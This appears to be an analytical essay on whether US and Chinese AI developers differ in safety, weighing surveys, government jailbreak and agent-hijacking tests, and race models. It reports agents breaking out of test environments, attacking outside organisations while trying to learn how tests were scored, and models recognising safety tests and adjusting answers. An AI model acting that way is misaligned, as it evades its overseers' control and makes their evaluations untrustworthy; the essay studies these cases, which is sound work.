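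The trust ratings are more relevant to the asymmetry belief than the persuasion results, since people can be persuaded by a source they consider dangerous. But the ratings measure how people see a chatbot's character, and a person can find DiscoveryAI more caring than ZhengheAI without believing that DiscoveryAI's developers could keep a much more powerful system under control.

### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

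Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI. Participants rated their cognitive and affective trust in China's DeepSeek and America's ChatGPT on five-point scales. Cognitive trust covered whether the model was capable and reliable. Affective, or emotional, trust covered whether people would share their feelings with the model and expect it to understand their needs.

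DeepSeek scored higher on both cognitive trust (3.58 against 3.50) and affective trust (3.44 against 3.18). The table compares these gaps with those in the American experiment, in standard deviations. The two studies used different questions and designs, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Type of trust | Americans' preference for the "American" model | Chinese users' preference for DeepSeek |
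|---|---|---|
| In its character, or emotional | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| In its competence | 0.00 | 0.13 |

In both countries people favoured the domestic model more for its apparent warmth or good intentions than for its competence. This fits the idea that people judge their own side's intentions more generously than its abilities. But the Chinese participants, unlike the American ones, were comparing two different products, so some or all of their preference may have been deserved. DeepSeek might handle Chinese idioms and manners better, and users in China generally have to get around restrictions to reach ChatGPT.

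The survey began in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released a model that drew worldwide attention. Many of the participants were students, and all had recently used a foreign model, so they were probably more open to foreign technology than most people in China.

Huang and colleagues found that the preference depended on how much people trusted their government, which they measured with questions such as whether the officials in charge of AI were trustworthy. Among people with low trust, DeepSeek and ChatGPT got almost the same ratings for competence (3.36 and 3.38), and DeepSeek was only slightly ahead on affective trust (3.20 to 3.11). Among those with high trust, DeepSeek led by 3.81 to 3.62 on competence and by 3.68 to 3.25 on affective trust.

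The survey can't show that trusting the government makes people trust domestic AI, since something else, such as patriotism, could cause both. But if people do judge an AI by the government behind it, some Chinese users may trust Chinese AI for the same reason Anthropic distrusts it, which is its connection to the CCP. Better tests of the models wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about the government.

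### Whom does the public trust to govern AI?

Neither study asked people to compare governments, but Huang and colleagues mention parallel surveys from 2025 in which Li did. In both China and the United States, respondents trusted their own government most and their country's rival least in the global governance of AI. This is the closest of these findings to a public version of the asymmetry belief.

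The two publics could both be right if each was thinking only of its own interests. A survey could help show whether they were by asking who would govern AI best for people in a third country.

The publics of rival countries agree to some extent about military AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. In every country, the least popular use of military AI was a weapon that could kill without human control. So Americans who worry that China would let machines decide to kill share that worry, to some extent, with the Chinese public, which has little power to stop its government.

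People who saw more risks in AI were also more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary. Someone who thought AI was dangerous mainly in an enemy's hands might give the same answers. The survey had no question about whose AI people feared, so we can't tell from it how common that view is.

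### The untested elites

The participants in these studies were members of the public, and none of the studies asked ministers, generals or the heads of AI companies, whose beliefs matter most for policy, to rate the four claims. Their public statements show that the asymmetry belief exists among them, but not how common or sincere it is. These statements also overrepresent people who want to speak about China, and confident warnings are more likely to make the news than doubtful ones.

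Researchers who study elites could learn a lot by adding a third country. They could ask American officials how likely American, Chinese and French developers are to lose control of the same powerful system, and how likely each government is to abuse it. Officials who distrusted only China might be judging it by its form of government or its record. Officials who also rated France much less safe than the United States would be harder to defend on those grounds, unless they knew of a real difference between French and American precautions. Researchers could then ask Chinese officials the same questions about China, the United States and a country friendly to China, to see whether they also made an exception for their own country.

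## Does the evidence support that belief?

Anthropic's argument that Chinese developers take fewer precautions relies partly on a US government test from September 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sent AI models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safety training. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

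R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI evaluated, so the agency hadn't picked the easiest target. But CAISI wasn't neutral. President Trump had told it in his AI Action Plan to assess the AI of America's adversaries, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI might have chosen tests that suit American models, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap between 8% and 94%.

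### Later tests of Chinese models

The 94% figure describes one company's model from 2025, and newer Chinese models have had mixed results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested a model from the Beijing company Z.ai with 30 malicious requests about hacking, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times.

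CAISI also tried to hijack agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, by hiding instructions in their emails, calendars and documents. In 2025, agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on leading American models. Public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI developed attacks for each specific model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other downloadable models, but not as long as American models that can't be downloaded.

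GLM-5.2 did worse on other tests. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. It also never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, when the requests didn't sound malicious. The safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, similarly didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI carried out with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

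Neither assessment tested both countries' safeguards in the same way. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, it used the American models as the public gets them, including the filters that companies add. It downloaded the Chinese models, ran them on its own servers without such filters, and didn't test Z.ai's online service. This is sensible for assessing the risk from criminals, who can download GLM-5.2 and run it the same way. The comparison is less useful for judging how careful Z.ai's engineers are, because the American results include precautions that the Chinese results leave out.

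In the Kimi K3 assessment, the American models were tested with their filters off so that the evaluators could measure their capabilities. The assessment therefore shows that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak, but not that American safeguards were stronger.

### Misuse and loss of control

Even perfectly matched versions of these tests would leave most of the asymmetry belief untested, because the belief is about developers' control and governments' intentions. Refusal tests measure how easily an outsider, such as a criminal, can get dangerous help from a model. They are indirect evidence about control, since a company that neglects one kind of safety may well neglect the other.

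But a model could refuse every request to hack a company and still break into one while carrying out a harmless task. Another might explain to anyone how to make a weapon but never try to escape the computer its developers confined it to.

Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, measures safeguards against misuse separately from safety against loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes how the group tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, for risks involving hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A government that cited only its models' improved refusals of harmful requests could therefore be too confident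 that those models will stay under control.

### What developers publish

Anthropic also points out that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures measure openness, and a company may run tests it doesn't publish. For example, Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it checked them.

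Some testing in China also happens out of public view. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated institute, released an evaluation of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine as medium risk and only four as safer. But according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT reports most of its test results anonymously. Chinese officials may therefore know which models are dangerous while the people who use them can't find out.

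Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. They also thought China's AI safety field was far less mature than America's. A reader called the article misleading because DeepSeek and other large companies had reported in July 2025 how they were carrying out similar Chinese commitments. This is a fair addition, but a company's report on its own compliance needs checking in any country.

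American companies publish more, but what they publish also has weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading American developers had fuller safety plans, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. It also urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. The evidence that American developers are more open about their precautions is therefore stronger than the evidence that those precautions are adequate, particularly if a company can drop them when they become inconvenient.

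### Models that anyone can download

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot deliberately give up some control over their models by releasing the weights, which anyone can download and modify. Users can remove the safety training, so CAISI treats its results on GLM-5.2 as a lower limit on how easy the model is to misuse. If a developer discovers a problem after release, it can't take back the copies.

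This risk comes from how a company releases a model, not from the company's nationality. One of the American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight. A fair comparison would match open models with open models, then separately assess how many each country releases and how capable they are.

Open models can also help defenders. In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that American models with tighter restrictions had proved less useful. The readiness to help with hacking that worried CAISI may have helped Hugging Face.

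### Drexel's argument about safety culture

Bill Drexel makes a broader claim in CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025). He considers how diplomatic agreements, industry forums and each country's safety culture could influence the risk of an AI catastrophe. He concludes that China's "deficient safety culture" is probably the greatest source of danger, despite the Chinese government's regulations. He therefore thinks spreading American AI around the world may do more for safety than negotiating limited agreements with China.

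Drexel grants that China has regulations, so new ones can't refute his claim. His claim is about what engineers and managers do when a rule is inconvenient or doesn't exist. Better evidence would be whether Chinese companies delay products over safety concerns, report their accidents and listen to employees who raise problems.

There are a few signs of such behaviour. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai was releasing its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages. In October it reported that the makers of Kimi had curbed its use for offensive hacking and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. These are small steps, and it is too early to know whether they will last under commercial pressure.

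Drexel's conclusion also depends on American safety culture, since replacing Chinese AI with American AI helps only if the American systems are safer. He wrote in April 2025, when much less was known about how American developers would handle powerful agents.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

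On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during faulty evaluations that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September, Amodei admitted that milder incidents had happened across the industry, which makes it hard to blame one careless company.

These incidents refute the strongest form of the first claim, that American developers will keep control of their AI, because American developers had already lost control of some of it, at least for a few days. The incidents don't refute the weaker claim that American developers are less likely to lose control than Chinese ones. They also provide little evidence about the far worse possibility of an AI that nobody can stop, since OpenAI managed to contain its agents.

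Chinese models have shown similar behaviour. The Straits Times reported that in August Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British AISI test environment, and mentioned no outside victim. Neo Research put Chinese models into fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of whether a model recognised the test and adjusted its answers. GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%.

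The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning rather than better principles. A model may look well behaved partly because it reasons too poorly to detect a test. If so, a country's AI could become more dangerous as it improves, even if its developers remain just as careful.

### China's safety framework

China's own policy documents give little support to the belief that Chinese officials don't care about losing control of AI. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. Amodei gave much the same warning that month. The framework lists preventing loss of control among its principles and has an appendix on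 managing the risks of AI agents.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee published the framework on 14 September under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The 2024 edition had already raised the concern that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. But the new edition also describes AI innovation as the first priority, and the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the 2025 edition was not binding, though a useful guide to official thinking.

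China also has some firmer rules. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy that requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. On 1 September, a senior official at the internet regulator warned about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as had happened at OpenAI.

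The Standard also notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Amodei has. China relies on duties for developers, official standards and outside testing. These could work well, but Japan's experience at Fukushima shows how little written duties achieve when a regulator is too close to the industry it promotes. The Chinese and American governments both promote AI as well as regulate it.

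### Why counting incidents is misleading

By the summer of 2026, the public knew of more break-ins by American agents than by Chinese ones. Someone could conclude that American developers were worse at controlling their AI. But the number of incidents people hear about depends on three things:

known incidents = agent runs × chance of an incident per run × share of incidents that become public

The invented figures below show how badly the raw count can mislead.

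| | American agents | Chinese agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a break-in is possible | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Break-ins per 100,000 runs | 1 | 4 |
| Total break-ins | 10 | 4 |
| Share that become public | 80% | 25% |
| Known break-ins | 8 | 1 |

In this example, the American agents are four times safer per run but have eight times as many known break-ins. But if Chinese companies ran as many agents and published every incident, a shorter list would be a sign of better control.

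The first row depends partly on whether agents are good enough at hacking to break into a company. The most capable American models were ahead on this in 2026. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. CAISI (2026) estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models overall. Some American incidents may therefore be early examples of what will happen in China. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so Chinese developers may not have long to prepare.

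Differences in openness are harder to measure. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins, which a more secretive company might have hidden. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI had found out that its own agents were involved. A foreign victim of a Chinese agent might also disclose an attack, though it might never learn where the agent came from. The lack of known attacks by Chinese agents is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that there have been few.

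The same caution applies to the tests that make American AI look better. American companies publish more evaluations, and American officials have orders to look for problems in Chinese models. *Red Lines*, a report on seven leading Chinese developers, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of advanced Chinese systems within 72 hours of their release. It also argues that people should judge the risk of Chinese AI by what it can do, not by how far behind it is. Both proposals are reasonable, and applying them to American systems as well would show whether the Chinese ones are unusually dangerous.

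### How each government uses AI

The two remaining claims are about governments, so tests of models can't settle them. The surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang supports the belief that the Chinese government would abuse powerful AI at home. The government also shapes the output of Chinese models. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

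The American government has overstepped too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was secretly collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. An appeals court found the programme unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended this bulk collection the same year. In 2020, police in Detroit arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to stop making arrests based on such a match alone.

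These cases don't make the two governments equivalent. Americans could sue, report the abuses and change the law, while people in Xinjiang who object to surveillance risk prison. But the phone records programme ran for years before a leak exposed it. American institutions corrected the abuse only after failing to prevent it, and AI could help a government do much more harm before anyone found out.

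American companies have also helped other governments watch their citizens. Drexel wants the United States to compete harder with China, but he acknowledges that American technology companies abroad "often accommodate, if not actively support" the use of technology for authoritarian control. An American company's AI can therefore harm people who have no recourse in American courts.

The military record is less favourable to the United States. A US Central Command official told Bloomberg in 2024 that AI had helped American forces find targets for air strikes in the Middle East that February. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying AI too, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations. But unlike the United States, China hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

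China has also had fewer chances to misuse AI in war, so nobody can be confident about how it would behave in one. It may have fought less because it was less aggressive or because it was weaker. The record of the two armed forces since 1979 is therefore not a good enough reason to treat Chinese military AI as a sign of bad intentions and American military AI as a sign of responsibility. The Chinese government's refusal to rule out taking Taiwan by force might be a better reason.

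### Tests that could separate bias from judgment

Better tests could separate a real difference in safety from national favouritism. The evaluators who score the answers shouldn't know which country a model comes from. Hiding the model's name may not be enough, because a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre may reveal that a model is Chinese. Evaluators could score political censorship separately and remove anything else that identifies a model. CAISI used other AI models to grade many of the answers, so researchers should also check whether those graders favour answers from models similar to them.

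Blind scoring helps little if the models were tested under different conditions. For GLM-5.2, CAISI could first compare every model without added filters, then compare each company's public service with all its protections. If American models were far safer in the second comparison but no safer in the first, American users would still be better protected, but the advantage would come from the filters rather than the models' training.

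Evaluators should also choose the tests and decide what counts as passing before they see any results. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released roughly two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish. The gap was eight months on a set of tests that CAISI had committed to beforehand. These tests measured ability, but a developer or government could overestimate the safety of its own models in the same way by choosing safety tests that they pass.

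It would be even better to let the rival choose some of the tests. Suppose an American institute and a Chinese one each chose 100 tests and ran all 200 on both countries' models. The American models might pass 90 of the American tests and 80 of the Chinese ones, while the Chinese models passed 60 and 75. The American models would be ahead on both sets, so their advantage would be real. But they would lead by 30 points on the American tests and 5 points on the Chinese ones, so an American who had seen only the American results would greatly overestimate the advantage.

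Outside evaluators could help where the American and Chinese governments don't trust each other. Britain's AISI is more independent of American companies than CAISI is, but Chinese officials may still regard it as part of an American ally's government. A joint team from countries that use both American and Chinese AI might convince more people. It would need enough access to test for loss of control as well as refusals. That includes access to the agents companies use internally, since the public never sees many of the most dangerous tests.

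Finally, researchers could ask officials to predict the results beforehand and compare their predictions with the actual results. This would measure the officials' bias directly, which the test results alone can't do. An official who expects a Chinese model to fail 90% of the tests is too pessimistic if it fails 60%, even if American models fail only 20%. She would be right that the American models are safer but would exaggerate the difference.

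### Did believers change their minds?

The incidents of 2026 are themselves a rough test, because people who form their beliefs from evidence should have become less confident that American developers could control their AI. Suppose someone had thought there was an 80% chance that American developers had their agents well under control. She thought a year with a serious break-in was 10% likely if they did and 60% likely if they didn't. After the attack on Hugging Face, her estimate should be

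(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 40%

It is less clear how much the comparison with China should change. If even rich American companies that employ many safety researchers can't contain their agents, Chinese companies may struggle too. So a person could reasonably become more worried about both countries' AI and still think China's is more dangerous.

By September Amodei had become more worried about control, but he still credited American companies with preventing risks that Chinese projects would run. His view of the danger had changed much more than his view of who was responsible. This could be bias, or he could have good evidence that Chinese developers are worse.

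Chinese officials deserve the same scrutiny. The minister of state security issued his warning about American models a month after a Chinese model had escaped a British test environment. A foreign ministry spokesman was more even-handed, saying that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The regulator's warning about escapes likewise covered advanced models in general.

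A clearer sign of bias would be different explanations for similar events. Someone who attributes the attack on Hugging Face to a badly designed test, but Kimi K3's escape to Chinese safety culture, would need to show that the causes were different. Researchers could test for this bias by asking officials in both countries to explain the same escape, changing only the developer's nationality. They could also ask officials now what future incident at one of their own country's companies would change their minds, then compare the answers with their reactions when one happens.

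## What does the belief do to a decision to race?

A government that thinks a rival's AI would be more dangerous than its own has a reason to build powerful AI first, even if hurrying means taking fewer precautions. Whether that reason justifies racing depends on probabilities nobody knows, so the figures here are only illustrative.

Suppose country A's AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if A builds it carefully and a 15% chance if A hurries. If the rival builds first, the chance is 20%. These figures cover both losing control of the AI and a government abusing it. Hurrying raises A's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. The total risk is

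chance of being first × own risk + chance of being second × rival's risk

If A builds carefully, the overall risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. If A hurries, the risk is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 20% = 16%. A should therefore be careful, even though its AI would still be safer than the rival's if A hurried.

Now suppose A's officials misjudge the risks in the way the asymmetry belief encourages.

| Officials' estimates | Own risk, careful | Own risk, hurried | Rival's risk | Total if careful | Total if hurried |
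|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5% | 15% | 20% | 12.5% | 16% |
| Own risks understated | 2% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 7.2% |
| Rival's risk overstated | 5% | 15% | 40% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Both | 2% | 4% | 40% | 21% | 11.2% |

Either error alone makes hurrying look better. In the second row, the officials choose to hurry because they think it adds 2 percentage points of danger, when it really adds 10. If they had instead underestimated both of their own risks by 3 points, they would still have chosen care, by 11% to 13.6%.

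The errors can also be much smaller than these. With accurate figures for its own AI, A should hurry only if the rival's risk is above

(0.8 × 15% − 0.5 × 5%) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) ≈ 32%

If officials understate both of their own risks by a quarter, this threshold falls to about 24%. If they also overstate the rival's risk by a quarter, their estimate of it rises from 20% to 25%, which is above the threshold, so they decide to hurry. The officials Friedman surveyed made errors much larger than 5 points about ordinary facts of world politics.

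Hurrying can also be right. If the rival's AI really carried a 40% risk, the third row would be accurate, and the total risk would be 20% with hurrying and 22.5% with care. The same is true if hurrying added little danger. With a hurried risk of 8%, the total would be 10.4%, compared with 12.5% for care.

All these calculations assume that the rival carries on as before. If it hurries too, A's chance of being first might fall back to 50% and the rival's risk might rise to 30%. The total would then be 22.5%, and neither country would have gained any advantage.

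### A model in which everyone reacts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which every team adjusts its precautions to the others'. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

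The model represents hostility with a number, *e*, called enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. The researchers thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

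*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when *μ* is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
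|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity between the teams always reduces the risk. Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know least about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little reason to keep its precautions, since it would rarely win with them, and sometimes all the teams are weak and have this same incentive. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from races between closely matched teams.

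Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the second team could win by choosing a level just under 0.6, and it would, because it prefers a 60% chance of its own success to any chance of the leader succeeding. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could win only by making disaster certain. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

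This version partly supports the case for a secure lead, since a leader with a lead larger than *e* can choose complete safety. But a bigger lead doesn't help if enmity grows faster. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

The asymmetry belief affects the model mainly through *e*. Someone who thinks a rival government would abuse an AI it fully controlled will set *e* high. She may be right, and the model takes her preferences as given.

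Armstrong and colleagues list several things their model leaves out, including varying levels of enmity between teams, vague information about capabilities, and uncertainty about how safe each team is. The last omission matters most here because every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, so none can have an illusion of control. The model also has no treaties or inspections, and no team can attack another before the race ends.

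The result on information concerns what teams know about capability, so it doesn't directly apply to Amodei's proposed evaluators inside AI companies, who would mainly report on safety. The model doesn't let one team check another's precautions. The researchers also warned that secrecy about capability could make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

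Anthropic argues that a close race would make governments as well as companies careless, because a government that fears falling behind will be reluctant to regulate. It also thinks talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States had a large lead.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. Today's models do go wrong in these ways, and he thinks studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. But according to Bauschard, he also argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more, which may be less than the year or two Amodei wants. This helps explain why Anthropic wants tighter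 limits on chips. It cites an analysis that expects Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

A secure lead would reduce A's risk in the earlier example. If A could build carefully and still have an 80% chance of being first, the total risk would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, which is lower than the risk of either original option.

However, A gets this benefit only if it uses the lead to be careful. Officials who believe that hurrying adds 2 points of risk instead of 10 will see little reason to slow down once they are ahead. The asymmetry belief can therefore make officials want a lead but less likely to use it for safety. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" and opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, but added that it needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China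 leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Does seeking a lead provoke the rival?

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he worries about how Chinese leaders would see an overwhelming American lead. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. This is an example of the commitment problem Fearon described.

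Anthropic and Bauschard could both be right, because Anthropic describes the benefits of a secure lead, while Bauschard describes the danger of pursuing one. In the example, a secure lead reduced the total risk from 12.5% to 8%. If pursuing that lead had about a 5% chance of starting an equally disastrous war, the benefit would disappear.

China's reactions to American chip limits have been fairly mild so far. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, because China is trying to develop its own. But these are reactions to an American lead of months, so they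 are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they expected to fall permanently behind.

Bauschard also asks what a lead would consist of. One country might have the best models while the other makes more robots and drones, and a model can't win a war without factories, energy and trained people. This is a good objection to the claim that a Chinese lead in models would let China dominate democracies. It also weakens his own warning, since an American lead in models would threaten China less for the same reasons.

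### Do hostile descriptions make cooperation harder?

Calling a rival dangerous might make it harder to work with that rival, even if the description is accurate. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He suggests talking instead about what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms talks. He also mentions an unnamed study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat.

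An experiment in *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) fits that description. In 2018, the researchers told 1,000 Americans about the danger from the terrorist group ISIS. Participants then read that the country's top military officer and the head of the CIA thought the United States needed to cooperate with Iran to defeat ISIS, and that a fictional senator who had opposed cooperation now supported it. Some read that the senator had earlier said only that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. Others read that he had called Iran's rulers an "apocalyptic cult" and compared an agreement with them to one with the devil. The researchers also varied the senator's party.

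When the senator was a Republican, the harsher language reduced average support for cooperation with Iran from 2.85 to 2.45 on a four-point scale. The estimated chance that a participant would strongly support cooperation fell from 20% to 9%, and the chance of strong opposition rose from 7% to 16%. For a Democratic senator, the effect was just over a third as large. Across all the groups, 64% of participants still supported cooperation.

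The experiment supports Falcucci's general point more than his complaint about Amodei. Both versions of the senator had been hostile to Iran, so the experiment measured the effect of adding demonising language to plain opposition. Calling a government authoritarian or dangerous is much milder than comparing it to the devil. Participants may also have trusted the senator less because he had reversed such an extreme position.

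Falcucci acknowledges that the participants were members of the public. Ghosn and Bayram suspect that leaders are less affected because they have more information. They note that Ronald Reagan signed a missile agreement with the Soviet Union after calling it an "evil empire". But a president who wants an agreement may need the support of voters who still believe the earlier speeches.

### What has the US–China dialogue produced?

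The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while China's State Council called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led a first exchange that month. The governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

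The talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said, before travelling to Shenzhen in November, that the talks also aimed to share good methods for testing advanced models.

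Sharing test methods could help both countries. In the example, if sharing cut the rival's risk from 20% to 10%, the total risk for a careful country A would fall from 12.5% to 7.5%, slightly below the risk with a secure lead. People who think the rival's AI is especially dangerous should be particularly keen on sharing, provided the methods don't also help the rival build AI faster.

In November, Bessent still described the incident channel as a goal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. If officials believed the warning, it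 could stop them from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

The most specific result so far is an understanding about military AI. On 20 November, a day after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

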